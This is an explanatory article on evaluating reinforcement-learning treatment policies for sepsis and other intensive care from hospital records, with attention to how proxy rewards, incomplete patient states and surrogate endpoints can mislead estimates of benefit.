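# Offline evaluation of clinical treatment policies when the true reward is unknown

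## What is a clinical treatment policy, and why is it evaluated from old records?

A clinical treatment policy is a rule that maps a patient's recorded condition to a treatment, or to a set of probabilities over treatments. A dosing protocol is a simple example. Researchers also derive policies from hospital records using reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions. They have done this for HIV drugs, epilepsy, mechanical ventilation and sepsis. Before such a policy guides care, its developers want to know whether patients would do better under it. They usually estimate this from the records of patients whose clinicians used their own judgment. This is called offline evaluation, or off-policy evaluation (OPE) in the technical literature. The result depends on a score that stands in for what is good for the patient, and on records that leave out part of the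 patient's condition.

### A patient with sepsis

An invented patient, a 71-year-old man who weighs 80 kg, comes into intensive care with pneumonia. His mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, is 57 mm Hg, and his blood lactate is high, a sign that his tissues may be getting too little blood. He has sepsis, which the international treatment guideline *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) defines as life-threatening acute organ dysfunction due to infection. The guideline reports about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year. Because his circulation is also failing, he is probably in septic shock, which carries a higher risk of death.

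The clinicians have two main treatments to keep blood moving through his organs while antibiotics treat the infection. Intravenous fluid, mostly salt solution, fills the circulation and gives the heart more to pump. Vasopressors, above all norepinephrine, tighten the blood vessels and raise blood pressure. The SGEM (2026), an emergency-medicine review site, notes that too much fluid can worsen swelling in the lungs and other tissues. There is also concern that vasopressors may cause ischaemia, a lack of blood supply to tissue.

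Although sepsis is common, how much of each to give, and when, is not well settled. The Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM)'s *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or 2.4 litres for this man, based on low-certainty evidence. It suggests vasopressors if the pressure then stays low, based on very low-certainty evidence. For a patient whose organs still lack blood flow after the first 30 mL/kg, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. The advice on blood pressure is firmer. The panel advises a first MAP target of 65 mm Hg rather than a higher one, based on moderate-certainty evidence, but suggests a range of 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 and older.

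A large trial, ARISE FLUIDS (Peake, Macdonald and colleagues, 2026), has since compared two broad strategies for early septic shock. It randomly assigned patients to restricted fluid with early vasopressors, or to more fluid with later vasopressors. The median volume of fluid given over 24 hours was 1,140 mL in the first group and 2,248 mL in the second. Among the 963 patients analyzed, the median number of days alive and out of hospital by day 90 was 76 in both groups (95% confidence interval for the difference, −2.7 to 2.7 days). Fluid on the lungs was less common with early vasopressors (0.6% against 5.0%).

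That is good evidence that neither strategy is much better on average. It doesn't show whether some patients need one and some the other, or what dose this man should get at hour 30. The averages could be this close whether matching the dose to the patient would bring large gains or none. Researchers study treatment policies because they hope to find such gains.

### Turning the stay into a decision process

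Analysts usually start by dividing the stay into four-hour blocks, so that 72 hours become 18 steps. For each step they note a state (the measurements on record), an action (the treatment given) and a reward (a number for how well things went). Most sepsis studies define the actions with a grid of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels, which gives 25 possible actions. For each treatment, the lowest level is zero, and the other four each hold a quarter of the nonzero doses that clinicians gave. In one widely used version, the top fluid level starts at 530 mL per four hours, so the grid does not distinguish 600 mL from 2,400 mL.

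Four of the invented patient's 18 steps might look like this, with vasopressor doses in micrograms per kilogram per minute:

| Hours | Part of the recorded state | Treatment | Fluid level, vasopressor level | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | MAP 57, lactate 4.1 | 2,400 mL fluid, no vasopressor | 5, 1 | 0 |
| 4–8 | MAP 61, lactate 3.6 | 400 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.10 | 4, 3 | 0 |
| 24–28 | MAP 66, more oxygen needed | 40 mL fluid, norepinephrine 0.25 | 2, 4 | 0 |
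| 68–72 | MAP 74, lactate 1.2 | neither | 1, 1 | +100 |

The reward is zero until the last step, when it is +100 because the man in this example is alive 90 days later. If he had died, it would have been −100. Other rewards are possible, including ones that score vital signs at every step.

A policy, written π, gives for each state the probability of each of the 25 actions. The clinicians' actual habits make up one such policy, the behaviour policy. The proposal under evaluation is the target policy. The value of a policy is the total reward that an average patient would collect if all treatment followed it:

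V(π) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ¹⁷r₁₈ | treatment follows π ]

Here r₁ to r₁₈ are the rewards at the 18 steps, and E stands for the average over patients and the chance events of their illness. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, the man's +100 at step 18 counts for 100 × 0.99¹⁷, or about 84.

A policy's value has meaning only relative to these choices. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) presents a simulated sepsis process, built from real records, for testing algorithms. It sets γ to 1 and gives a reward of 1 for survival and 0 for death, so a policy's value equals its survival rate in the simulation. The best possible policy scores 0.88, while the estimated clinician policy and a policy that chooses at random both score 0.78. Random choice scores this well partly because the simulation effectively restricts every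 policy to treatments that clinicians gave fairly often in each state. The paper warns against drawing medical conclusions from the simulation.

### When the recorded state is enough, and when it is not

Calculations of this kind normally treat the illness as a Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP the current state contains everything about the past that bears on what happens next. If two patients are in the same state and get the same treatment, their chances from then on are identical, whatever brought each of them there:

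P(next state | state, action, all earlier history) = P(next state | state, action)

A chess position comes close to this, since a player can choose a good move from the board with hardly any knowledge of the earlier moves.

A partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP) also has a true state that governs what happens next, but the decision-maker has only measurements that give partial information about it. Suppose a second man has the same blood pressure, lactate and heart rate as the first, but also has a weak heart. His doctor knows this, but the extracted data don't include it. The same litre of fluid may help the first man and flood the second man's lungs, yet the two men are in the same state in the data. Earlier measurements can contain information that the latest ones lack. For example, a fall in the second man's oxygen level after his last litre would suggest a heart problem.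 A good policy for a POMDP therefore uses the history, or a summary that keeps such information.

Intensive care is plainly partially observed, but analysts use the MDP anyway because it is far easier to compute with. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, describe how much depends on the way the state summarizes a patient's history. They ask whether the last dose of a drug such as a vasopressor is enough, or whether the state needs the cumulative dose or every administration. The answer depends on the clinical problem, and no statistical test can confirm that the data contain every factor that influenced both treatment and outcome.

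### Why not try the policy on patients?

If clinicians could follow the new policy for a few thousand patients, its value would be the average of the resulting rewards. But a bad policy injures people, and these methods easily produce bad policies. When Gottesman and colleagues ran a standard learning algorithm on sepsis records, the policies it produced tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. Almost none had gone untreated, so the records contained little evidence that minimal treatment would fail, and the algorithm favoured it. A clinician would spot that mistake at once, but might miss subtler ones.

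A policy can be tested in a trial once there is some reason to believe in it, but trials are slow. The ARISE FLUIDS trial enrolled patients at 51 sites for four years to compare two strategies. With 25 possible actions at each of 18 steps, there are about 10²⁵ treatment sequences, and a research group may train hundreds of candidate policies in a week. Researchers therefore need another way to decide which of these policies, if any, deserves a trial.

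Offline evaluation estimates V(π) for the target policy from the records of patients treated under the behaviour policy. This is easy for the clinicians' own policy, because the analyst only has to average the observed outcomes. It is harder for a new policy, because each patient's record holds only one course of treatment and its result. The invented patient received 2.4 litres of fluid in his first four hours. If the target policy would have given him 250 mL and norepinephrine instead, his record does not contain the outcome of that treatment. The analyst has to estimate it from similar patients who were treated that way, or from a statistical model of them. The recorded state determines which patients count as similar.

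### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, a sepsis treatment policy that Komorowski, Celi and colleagues derived from one set of American hospital records and evaluated on another (*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, 2018).

The first dataset came from MIMIC-III, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care, which covers 61,532 intensive-care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital between 2001 and 2012. Researchers can obtain it after taking a course in data protection and signing an agreement, and it is now widely used in the field. The second came from the eICU Research Institute database (eRI), owned by Philips, with more than 3.3 million admissions to 459 units across the United States. Its data were recorded unevenly. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for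 sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) mentions over 10,000 different free-text labels for norepinephrine prescriptions alone. The team left out 331 of the 459 units because their data were too sparse. After further exclusions, 17,083 admissions with sepsis remained from MIMIC-III and 79,073 from eRI.

For each admission, the team extracted 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and chronic illnesses, from up to 72 hours around the onset of sepsis. A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour blocks of MIMIC-III data into 750 groups with similar measurements. These groups were the states, along with two more for death and discharge. The actions were the 25 cells of the dose grid. The reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death, and γ was 0.99. The team estimated the transition probabilities of an MDP by counting how often patients moved from one state to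 another after each action, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They solved the MDP for the action with the highest expected return in each state. They repeated the procedure 500 times with different samples of the data and kept the policy whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

On the eRI patients, the median estimate of value was 56.9 for the clinicians' policy and 84.5 for the AI policy. The paper concluded that the value of the AI Clinician's choices was "on average reliably higher" than that of human clinicians, and reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses came closest to the recommended ones. In general, the AI policy gave less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians did. The eRI patients were on vasopressors 17% of the time and would have been on them 30% of the time under the AI policy. Imperial College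 London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* presented the result to the public and described the two databases together as the records of 96,000 US patients.

These values can be converted into death rates. If an average stay lasts about 14 steps, as in the data behind the model, a survivor's +100 is discounted to about 88 and a death counts for about −88. The clinicians' 56.9 then corresponds to a death rate of roughly 18%, close to the 16.4% of eRI patients who actually died in hospital. The AI policy's 84.5 corresponds to about 2%. For that to be literally true, doses of fluid and vasopressor would have to be responsible for most deaths from sepsis. This is hard to believe, because a trial found similar outcomes despite large differences in both. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to such recommendations, cites a milder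 but still dramatic estimate for models of this type, a fall in mortality from around 13% to around 5%.

Other researchers soon disputed the evaluation. In a 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues stressed that they had tested the system only on past records and that it was "nowhere near ready as a medical device".

### Three questions behind one number

When a figure such as 84.5 looks too good, there is more than one place for the error to be. Let B(π) be the real benefit to patients under a policy, imagined on the same scale as the reward. Nobody can write B down in full, which is why researchers use a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in such as survival. Let V(π) be the policy's true value under that proxy. Let Vₛ(π) be the value an analyst would calculate from unlimited records of the same kind, treating the recorded state as complete. And let V̂(π) be the estimate from the records at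 hand. Then, for any policy,

V̂ − B = (V − B) + (Vₛ − V) + (V̂ − Vₛ)

The difference V − B concerns whether the reward is the right one. Survival at 90 days is a better proxy than most, but it gives the same +100 to a patient who goes home well and to one who never lives independently again. Prescott and colleagues point out that many survivors of sepsis are left with new or worse physical, cognitive and mental problems. The reward also changed between the two databases, because eRI has no 90-day follow-up and the AI Clinician's test there used death in hospital instead. Among the MIMIC-III patients, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% died within 90 days, so a reward based on hospital death would have missed about two in five of the deaths within 90 days.

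The size of Vₛ − V depends on whether the state is complete. Very sick patients may receive fluid earlier and die more often than others, so early fluid looks harmful if the record does not capture how sick they were. The AI Clinician paper acknowledges that its data represent a patient's physiology only in part and that its MDP is an approximation. Grouping the measurements into clusters loses more information. When Gottesman and colleagues (2018) used 100 clusters and changed only the random starting point of the clustering, the resulting policies agreed with the original one on only about 26% of treatment choices.

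The remaining term, V̂ − Vₛ, is the statistical error in estimating the policy's value for the reward and state the analyst has chosen. It comes from chance and from any bias in the estimation method. Both tend to be worse when the target policy departs from what clinicians usually did, because fewer patient records are then relevant to it.

In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) offer readers of such studies similar checks: whether the algorithm had all the variables that influenced decisions, how much data the evaluation really used, and whether the policy will behave as intended on future patients. The last check groups a badly chosen reward with recording errors and changes in practice between hospitals or years. Treating the reward as a separate source of error is useful because each source has a different remedy. Data from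 more patients of the same kind reduces V̂ − Vₛ but not the other two terms. Richer records that include the bedside notes and the echocardiogram can reduce Vₛ − V. Neither remedy affects V − B. Because the three terms add, errors in different terms can also cancel and leave a plausible total.

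## What do researchers use as the reward, and what does each choice leave out?

The AI Clinician's reward was a single number at the end of each record that depended on whether the patient lived. Other groups have rewarded decreases in an organ-failure score, decreases in the predicted risk of death, or vital signs in a normal range. Because earlier sepsis studies had used different rewards, Raghu (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, had to choose one before comparing learning methods. The clinicians' policy has a value of 9.8 under his reward and 56.9 under the AI Clinician's, and the two figures cannot meaningfully be compared. Each reward also omits a different part of what patients want from treatment, so the error V − B changes with the reward.

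### Survival or death at the end

The simplest reward is zero at every step except the last:

r = +100 if the patient is alive at a set date, −100 if not

Peine, Hallawa and colleagues (2021), in *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, used a reward of this kind for VentAI, a policy that sets a mechanical ventilator. The paper illustrates VentAI with two patients who died within 90 days: a 46-year-old man with end-stage kidney disease and an 82-year-old man with fluid around the lungs. Their estimated rewards under VentAI's settings are +96 and +98. By the conversion used for the AI Clinician, +96 means at most a 2% chance of death, which is just as hard to believe.

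Survival matters to nearly every patient, but this reward measures little else. With a 90-day limit, deaths on day 2 and day 89 both score −100, while a death on day 91 scores +100. The reward leaves out disability among survivors. Harm from treatment affects it only if the harm kills the patient, so losing fingers to poor circulation on a high vasopressor dose does not change the reward. A death within 90 days scores −100 even if the patient chose to stop life support.

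### Why designers look for an earlier signal

Death is also a poor signal to learn from because it does not show which treatment decisions mattered. Dozens of other decisions may come between a litre of fluid in hour 2 and a death on day 60. Parbhoo, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) call mortality a sparse outcome for this reason in *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models*. Their sepsis records averaged 13 steps, so a survival reward would have given them one informative number for 13 treatment decisions.

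That number is also noisy, because many patients would live or die regardless of the dose. Suppose a policy lowered mortality from 18% to 16%, a valuable gain. By the standard formula, a randomized trial would need about 5,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Offline evaluation usually needs more patients, because many records provide little information about the target policy.

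A reward at every step gives the algorithm feedback within hours of each decision. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, accept that the whole long-term outcome is the proper goal, but note that it is easier to estimate how actions relate to short-term rewards. Parbhoo and colleagues took advice from clinical colleagues on choosing a reward, and remark that relatively little clinical literature addresses what sepsis treatment should optimize.

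### Organ-failure scores and predicted risk

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) gives each of six organ systems 0 to 4 points, for a total of 0 to 24, and a higher score means worse function. A reward can combine changes in SOFA and in blood lactate:

r = −a × (new SOFA − old SOFA) − b × (new lactate − old lactate)

The positive constants a and b set how much each change counts. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues used SOFA and lactate in a sepsis reward in 2017. The reward in Raghu's later comparison also increases when key measurements improve from one step to the next, and it adds a positive term for survival or a negative one for death at the end.

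A reward based on the SOFA score responds to treatment within hours, but part of the response is an artefact of how the score is calculated. Higher scores are worse, and the original version gives 4 points for circulation to a patient on more than 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, but only 1 to a patient on no vasopressor whose mean arterial pressure is below 70 mmHg. A policy can therefore improve the score by 3 points by stopping the drug too early and letting the pressure fall. The score also weights a point for the kidneys the same as a point for the brain, although patients may not value them equally.

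Another option is to let a statistical model predict the patient's risk of death and to reward any fall in it. Let f be the predicted probability of death before the step and f′ the probability after it. Lu and colleagues, following earlier work on sepsis, used the change in the log-odds of death within 30 days:

r = log( f / (1 − f) ) − log( f′ / (1 − f′) )

Under this reward, a fall in the risk of death from 20% to 10% earns 0.81, and a fall from 2% to 1% earns 0.70. Yet the first saves ten lives per hundred such patients, and the second saves one. A policy that maximizes this reward may therefore direct too much effort to patients who would probably survive anyway.

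Parbhoo and colleagues also used the log-odds of death in hospital, but with a different goal. They penalized the level at each step, rather than the change, and summed the penalties. For a patient whose risk stays at 10% for five steps, the change-based reward totals zero, while the level-based penalty totals about −11, which counts as good because lower is better.

Either version has the weaknesses of the prediction model. The model learns from patients who received ordinary care, so it predicts who will die under that care and does not isolate the effect of a dose. If its inputs leave out current treatment, a patient whose blood pressure is normal only because of a high vasopressor dose looks as if they need no drug. If the inputs include treatment, the model may link vasopressors with death because the sickest patients receive them, and the reward may then penalize a dose that helps.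 The reward also leaves out disability and patients' wishes, because the model predicts only death.

### Readings within a range

For a patient with low blood pressure, an obvious reward is MAP within a band. With 65 mm Hg as the lower limit and an upper limit U,

r = 1 if 65 ≤ MAP ≤ U, otherwise 0

A reward based only on whether mean arterial pressure (MAP) is below 65 mmHg gives a MAP of 64 the same score as a MAP of 40. A graded penalty, such as −(65 − MAP) whenever MAP is below 65, distinguishes the two. But neither reward accounts for the vasopressor dose used to reach that pressure. Since vasopressors raise MAP directly, a policy can increase its reward by giving more of them, and only trials can show whether patients benefit from that.

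Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, combine MAP with heart rate and pulsatility, the rise and fall of pressure with each beat, in their reward. Their patients depend on a temporary heart pump, and the policy sets how fast to reduce its support. The reward also subtracts a penalty for abrupt changes in pump level and adds a score for lowering the level while the patient is stable. In simulations based on the records of 379 patients, a policy trained to copy the clinicians had the worst score for physiology (0.18, against 0.69 for the team's own policy) but the best for weaning (0.35, against 0.17). Which of these two policies is better depends on how the scores are weighted. The paper describes its clinical measures as "author-designed proxies", and the team plans to have intensive-care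 doctors review them.

One of the earliest detailed rewards for intensive care comes from Prasad, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Weaning of Mechanical Ventilation*. Their policy decides every ten minutes whether a patient should be on the ventilator and how much sedation to give. For a vital sign v with limits vmin and vmax, the physiological part of the reward is

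C₁ × [ 1/(1 + e^−(v − vmin)) − 1/(1 + e^−(v − vmax)) + ½ ] − C₂ × max( 0, |v′ − v|/v − 0.2 )

where v′ is the next reading and the constants C₁ and C₂ set the weights. The bracket is close to 1.5 well inside the range and close to 0.5 well outside it. The team took its limits from clinicians at a Philadelphia hospital, who wanted a heart rate of at most 130. The bracket is then 1.0 at a heart rate of 130, 0.507 at 135 and 0.500 at 180, so almost nothing separates a slight excess from a dangerous one. The steepness also depends on the units. Unless the analyst rescales pH first, the curve hardly distinguishes a normal 7.4 from a dangerous 7.0. The C₂ term penalizes any change of more than 20% between readings, including a quick recovery.

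Further terms reward successful removal of the breathing tube and penalize time on the ventilator, reinserting the tube, and removing it when oxygen readings or ventilator settings do not meet the hospital's criteria. No term accounts for death. Prasad and colleagues excluded patients who were not successfully discharged from hospital, reasoning that better weaning would probably not have changed those outcomes. Yet they cite an association between prolonged ventilation and higher mortality. If a policy removed tubes so early that some patients died, neither the reward nor the selected records would reflect those deaths.

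A later ventilator study, *Defining Admissible Rewards for High Confidence Policy Evaluation* (2019), uses a simpler reward, a weighted sum of penalties for time on the ventilator, repeat intubation and abnormal vital signs. To set the weights, someone has to decide how many extra hours on a ventilator are as bad as one repeat intubation. Hospital records do not contain the answer, which is a reason to evaluate a policy under several sets of weights. In work on HIV, Parbhoo and colleagues weighted the logarithm of the amount of virus at −0.7, the logarithm of the immune-cell count at +0.6 and each viral mutation at −0.2. They weighted the amount of virus most heavily because it is often the earliest sign of treatment failure, and they also tried other weights.

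### A simulated patient scored by safe ranges

Researchers also use safe-range rewards in a simulator for testing evaluation methods. Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced the simulator in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* to show how a reviewer could find the patients whose outcomes a new policy would probably have changed. The simulated patient has a heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen level and glucose level, and may have diabetes. At each step the policy turns antibiotics, vasopressors and a ventilator on or off, which gives eight possible actions.

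Bennett and Kallus (2021), in *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, a paper on evaluation when part of the patient's state is hidden, adapted the simulator and gave it this reward:

| Heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen and glucose | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| All four safe, no treatment | +1 (cured) |
| All four safe, at least one treatment | 0 |
| One unsafe | −1 |
| Two unsafe | −2 |
| Three or four unsafe | −10 (dead) |

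The original reward also used the number of safe signs, with the same conditions for cure and death, but it was sparser. Bennett and Kallus changed it so that more steps would provide information. Their version also gives +1 at every remaining step after a cure and −10 at every remaining step after a death, so an early death lowers the total reward far more than a late one.

The simulator records vital signs only as discrete levels, so the reward cannot reflect small differences in how far a reading is outside its safe range. Unlike a plain count of safe signs, the reward penalizes treatment, but it penalizes antibiotics alone as much as all three treatments together. The simulator defines death as having three or more unsafe signs. No simulated patient can die with normal readings, so experiments in this simulator cannot show what happens when safe readings and survival do not coincide.

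### Two patients, three rewards

In real patients they can come apart. Consider two invented patients with 72 hours of records each, in 18 steps. Patient A receives high doses of norepinephrine throughout. All four vital signs stay in range, her SOFA score stays at 8, and she dies on day 20. Patient B has two signs out of range for the first 24 hours, after which all four are normal. His SOFA score falls from 8 to 2, and he is alive at 90 days. Both are on antibiotics for the full 72 hours. With γ = 1, so that later rewards count in full, their totals are:

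| Reward | Patient A | Patient B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| +100 if alive at 90 days, −100 if dead | −100 | +100 | B |
| Fall in SOFA score over 72 hours | 0 | +6 | B |
| Safe-range reward from the adapted simulator | 0 | −12 | A |

The safe-range reward ranks patient A, who died, above patient B. B loses 2 points at each of his first six steps, and the reward subtracts no more for A's high vasopressor dose than for B's antibiotics. A plain count of safe signs gives the same order, with 72 for A and 60 for B. SOFA ranks the two patients correctly in this case because it includes the vasopressor dose.

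The ranking of A and B also depends on when the record ends. Three weeks of data would include the time after B finished his antibiotics, when he would receive +1 at each step, and his total would exceed A's. A survival reward based on death in hospital also depends on when the record ends. If A had gone to a hospice on day 18, she would have counted as a survivor. One reversed pair barely changes an average over thousands of patients, but a policy that relies on high doses to keep readings normal could produce many patients like A.

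### Adding a reward without changing the goal

Designers might hope to keep survival as the goal and simply add smaller rewards along the way. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell worked out when this is safe. Let F be the reward added for a move from state s to state s′. It is potential-based if there is a function Φ, called the potential, such that

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

with Φ equal to zero once the episode is over. The theorem states that adding such an F never changes which policies are best. For any F without this form, there is some decision process in which adding it makes a worse policy come out best.

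The first half follows from adding up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps:

F₁ + γF₂ + … + γᵀ⁻¹F_T = −Φ(s₁)

The potential of every later state appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Only the potential of the first state remains, and treatment has not yet affected that state. Every policy's value therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same. The cancellation relies only on addition, so it holds even when the recorded state is incomplete.

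A safe-range count generally lacks this form. Let c(s) be the number of signs in range in state s, and suppose the patient earns c(s′) for moving to s′. A patient who stays in state s earns c(s), so the formula requires Φ(s) = −c(s)/(1 − γ). Putting that into the formula for a move from s to s′ gives

c(s′) = [ c(s) − γc(s′) ] / (1 − γ)

which is true only if c(s) = c(s′). The count is potential-based only if it never changes, and then it carries no information. With γ = 1, a potential-based reward must give nothing for staying in the same state, but the count gives 4 points per step for as long as all four signs are in range. Thirty extra steps in intensive care with normal readings would earn 120 points, more than the +100 for survival. A policy could gain by keeping patients there.

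The count can still serve as a potential. The patient then gains a point when a sign returns to its range and loses one when a sign leaves it, and the final step subtracts the remaining count. With γ = 1 and the survival reward, Patient B is ahead again, with a total of +100 − 2 = +98 to Patient A's −100 − 4 = −104.

Changes in SOFA or in log-odds come close to the required form, since they are differences between one state and the next. But the papers that use them generally don't subtract the last state's potential when the record ends. With γ = 1, the rewards then add up to the improvement from the first recorded state to the last, which depends on treatment. If these are the only rewards, the goal becomes a good score when the record stops. Researchers also use the term "reward shaping" more loosely. For example, Tumay and colleagues' pump-level penalty is meant to change which policy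 is best.

### How far the learned policy moves

Lu and colleagues tested how much a different reward matters on real records, which the theorem does not address. Using data from 7,956 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, they trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward of each action, and varied the reward and other design choices one at a time. They compared the doses the resulting policies recommended because they considered the usual estimates of value too unreliable.

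Their baseline used the log-odds reward, one-hour steps, past treatments as part of the state, and an LSTM network to summarize the patient's history. The alternative, long-term reward combined survival time with the SOFA score at the end of the stay, and a constant C set the balance between them. For every value of C they tried, the resulting policy recommended high fluid doses more often than the baseline. With C = 100, it recommended the top fluid dose 40% of the time, while the baseline recommended it 13% of the time and clinicians chose it 10% of the time. Policies trained on the long-term reward also varied more between runs that differed only in their random starting point.

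The reward may not account for all of this difference. With the long-term rewards, the team stopped training after 15,000 steps instead of 100,000 to avoid overfitting, and had to select the final policies by a different criterion. The formula, as printed, also scores some deaths above survival. A patient who lives for more than a year gets log(1 + (M − Y)/C), where M is the worst possible SOFA score and Y is the score at the end of the stay. A patient who dies sooner gets log(1 + the fraction of the year survived). With C = 100, a one-year survivor with no organ failure gets log(1.24), or 0.22, while a patient who dies on day 300 gets 0.60. This may be a misprint, because according to the accompanying text, survival time is all that matters when C is large. If the code contained the same formula, the policy was trained to favor a late death over survival.

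Other choices had effects at least as large, with the log-odds reward unchanged:

| Policy | Steps with no vasopressor | Steps with top fluid dose |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians, one-hour steps | 84% | 10% |
| Baseline | 40% | 13% |
| Different network for the history (GRU) | 23% | 8% |
| Past treatments left out of the state | 0% | 38% |
| Clinicians, four-hour steps | 74% | 13% |
| Learned policy, four-hour steps | 29% | 32% |
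| Baseline with different random starts | 27–48% | 6–14% |

These percentages probably understate the differences, since two policies can give the same mix of doses to different patients. Some of the results are plainly harmful. When the state left out past treatments, the policy recommended a vasopressor at every step. Even the baseline was five to seven times as likely as clinicians to give vasopressors to patients with SOFA scores below 5. It also rarely gave high-risk patients the top doses, which clinicians commonly gave them.

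The runs with different random starts used the same reward and records. The resulting policies had similar estimated values but differed considerably in how often they gave vasopressors. Lu and colleagues conclude that the algorithm could not identify which of these policies was better. They suggest looking for specific recommendations shared by policies trained under many different settings, and having clinicians and epidemiologists examine those first.

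## Does keeping vital signs in a safe range help patients?

A policy with a high value under a safe-range reward keeps more readings inside their limits, but it may not help more patients survive. Randomized trials can test whether it does. Simply comparing patients who have good and bad readings is not enough, because recovering patients tend to have normal readings whatever treatment they receive. Trial statisticians have long studied the same problem with surrogate endpoints, which are measurements that stand in for outcomes such as death. According to *Hard, harder, hardest*, a paper on why good surrogates are difficult to find, a surrogate should be measurable fairly soon after treatment and should reliably predict the treatment's effect on the clinical outcome. Predicting that effect is a stricter requirement than predicting which patients will do well.

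### The Prentice criterion and the surrogate paradox

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a way to check a surrogate within a trial. Let Z be the treatment, S the measurement and Y survival. The treatment has to affect both S and Y, S has to be related to Y, and

P(Y | S, Z) = P(Y | S)

This last condition, usually called the Prentice criterion, means that among patients with the same reading, knowing the treatment does not improve a prediction of survival. This is a strong assumption for blood pressure, because a man whose MAP is 72 without drugs would need to have the same chance of survival as a man whose MAP is 72 on a high dose of norepinephrine.

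Suppose that 60% of patients under usual care have a MAP in range after a day, and that a new drug increases this to 80%. The effect on deaths depends on whether the drug also does harm of its own (the figures are invented):

| | MAP in range | Deaths among those in range | Deaths among the rest | Deaths overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual care | 60% | 20% | 50% | 32% |
| New drug, criterion met | 80% | 20% | 50% | 26% |
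| New drug with a harm of its own | 80% | 30% | 60% | 36% |

In the last row, the drug improves the reading, and patients with good readings survive more often than the others, yet more patients die on the drug than under usual care. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* gives the real example of a drug for ventricular arrhythmias, which are heart rhythm disturbances. Regulators approved the drug because it reduced arrhythmias, which were associated with a higher risk of death from heart disease. Later trials found that it significantly increased cardiac deaths.

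A reward of 1 when mean arterial pressure is in range and 0 otherwise would average 0.8 with the new drug and 0.6 without it, whether or not the drug caused deaths.

A small causal diagram explains how the paradox can arise. It has four labels (vasopressor dose, blood pressure, survival and severity of illness) and five arrows. One arrow runs from dose to blood pressure and another from blood pressure to survival, and a safe-range reward relies on this path. A third goes straight from dose to survival. It stands for everything the drug does besides raising the pressure, such as reducing blood flow to the gut or disturbing the heart's rhythm. The last two run from severity to blood pressure and from severity to survival. If the effects simply add up, one more unit of the drug changes the chance of survival by

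a × b + c

where a is the rise in pressure per unit of drug, b is the gain in survival per unit of pressure, and c is the drug's effect by other routes. A safe-range reward reflects only a. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* points out that if the risk of lethal toxicity grows in step with the benefit that passes through the surrogate, a better surrogate may bring no gain in survival at all. Vasopressors could easily behave this way, since a higher dose increases both.

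Because severity affects both blood pressure and death, low pressure is associated with death even when b is zero. Severity also complicates the Prentice criterion. A trial randomizes the drug but not the blood pressure, so treated and untreated patients with the same MAP of 72 may not have been equally sick to begin with. The criterion can fail, or seem to hold, for that reason alone. Even when it does hold, a higher average MAP doesn't guarantee fewer deaths. A drug that raises MAP from 75 to 90 in most patients and lowers it from 60 to 45 in a few raises the average, but it could increase deaths even if it affected survival only through blood pressure.

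### A drug that raised blood pressure and deaths

Nitric oxide relaxes blood vessels, and in septic shock the body makes too much of it. The drug 546C88 blocks nitric oxide synthase, the enzyme that produces it, so the vessels tighten and blood pressure rises. Watson, Grover and colleagues (2004) compared the drug with placebo in *Cardiovascular effects of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor N G-methyl-L-arginine hydrochloride (546C88)*. Their main measure of success was whether shock had resolved at the end of a 72-hour treatment period.

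López and colleagues (2004) made survival at day 28 the main outcome of *Multiple-center, randomized, placebo-controlled, double-blind study of the nitric oxide synthase inhibitor 546C88*. They enrolled 797 patients in 124 intensive care units and adjusted the dose to keep mean arterial pressure between 70 and 90 mmHg while trying to withdraw other vasopressors. A designer could use this dosing rule almost unchanged as a reward for keeping vital signs in a safe range.

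By day 28, 259 of the 439 patients on the drug had died (59%), compared with 174 of the 358 on placebo (49%). That is about one extra death for every ten patients treated. The investigators stopped the trial early. Most of the excess adverse events involved the heart and circulation, including reduced cardiac output, heart failure and high pressure in the arteries of the lungs. Cardiovascular deaths made up a larger share of deaths in the drug group, and fewer patients in that group died of multiple organ failure.

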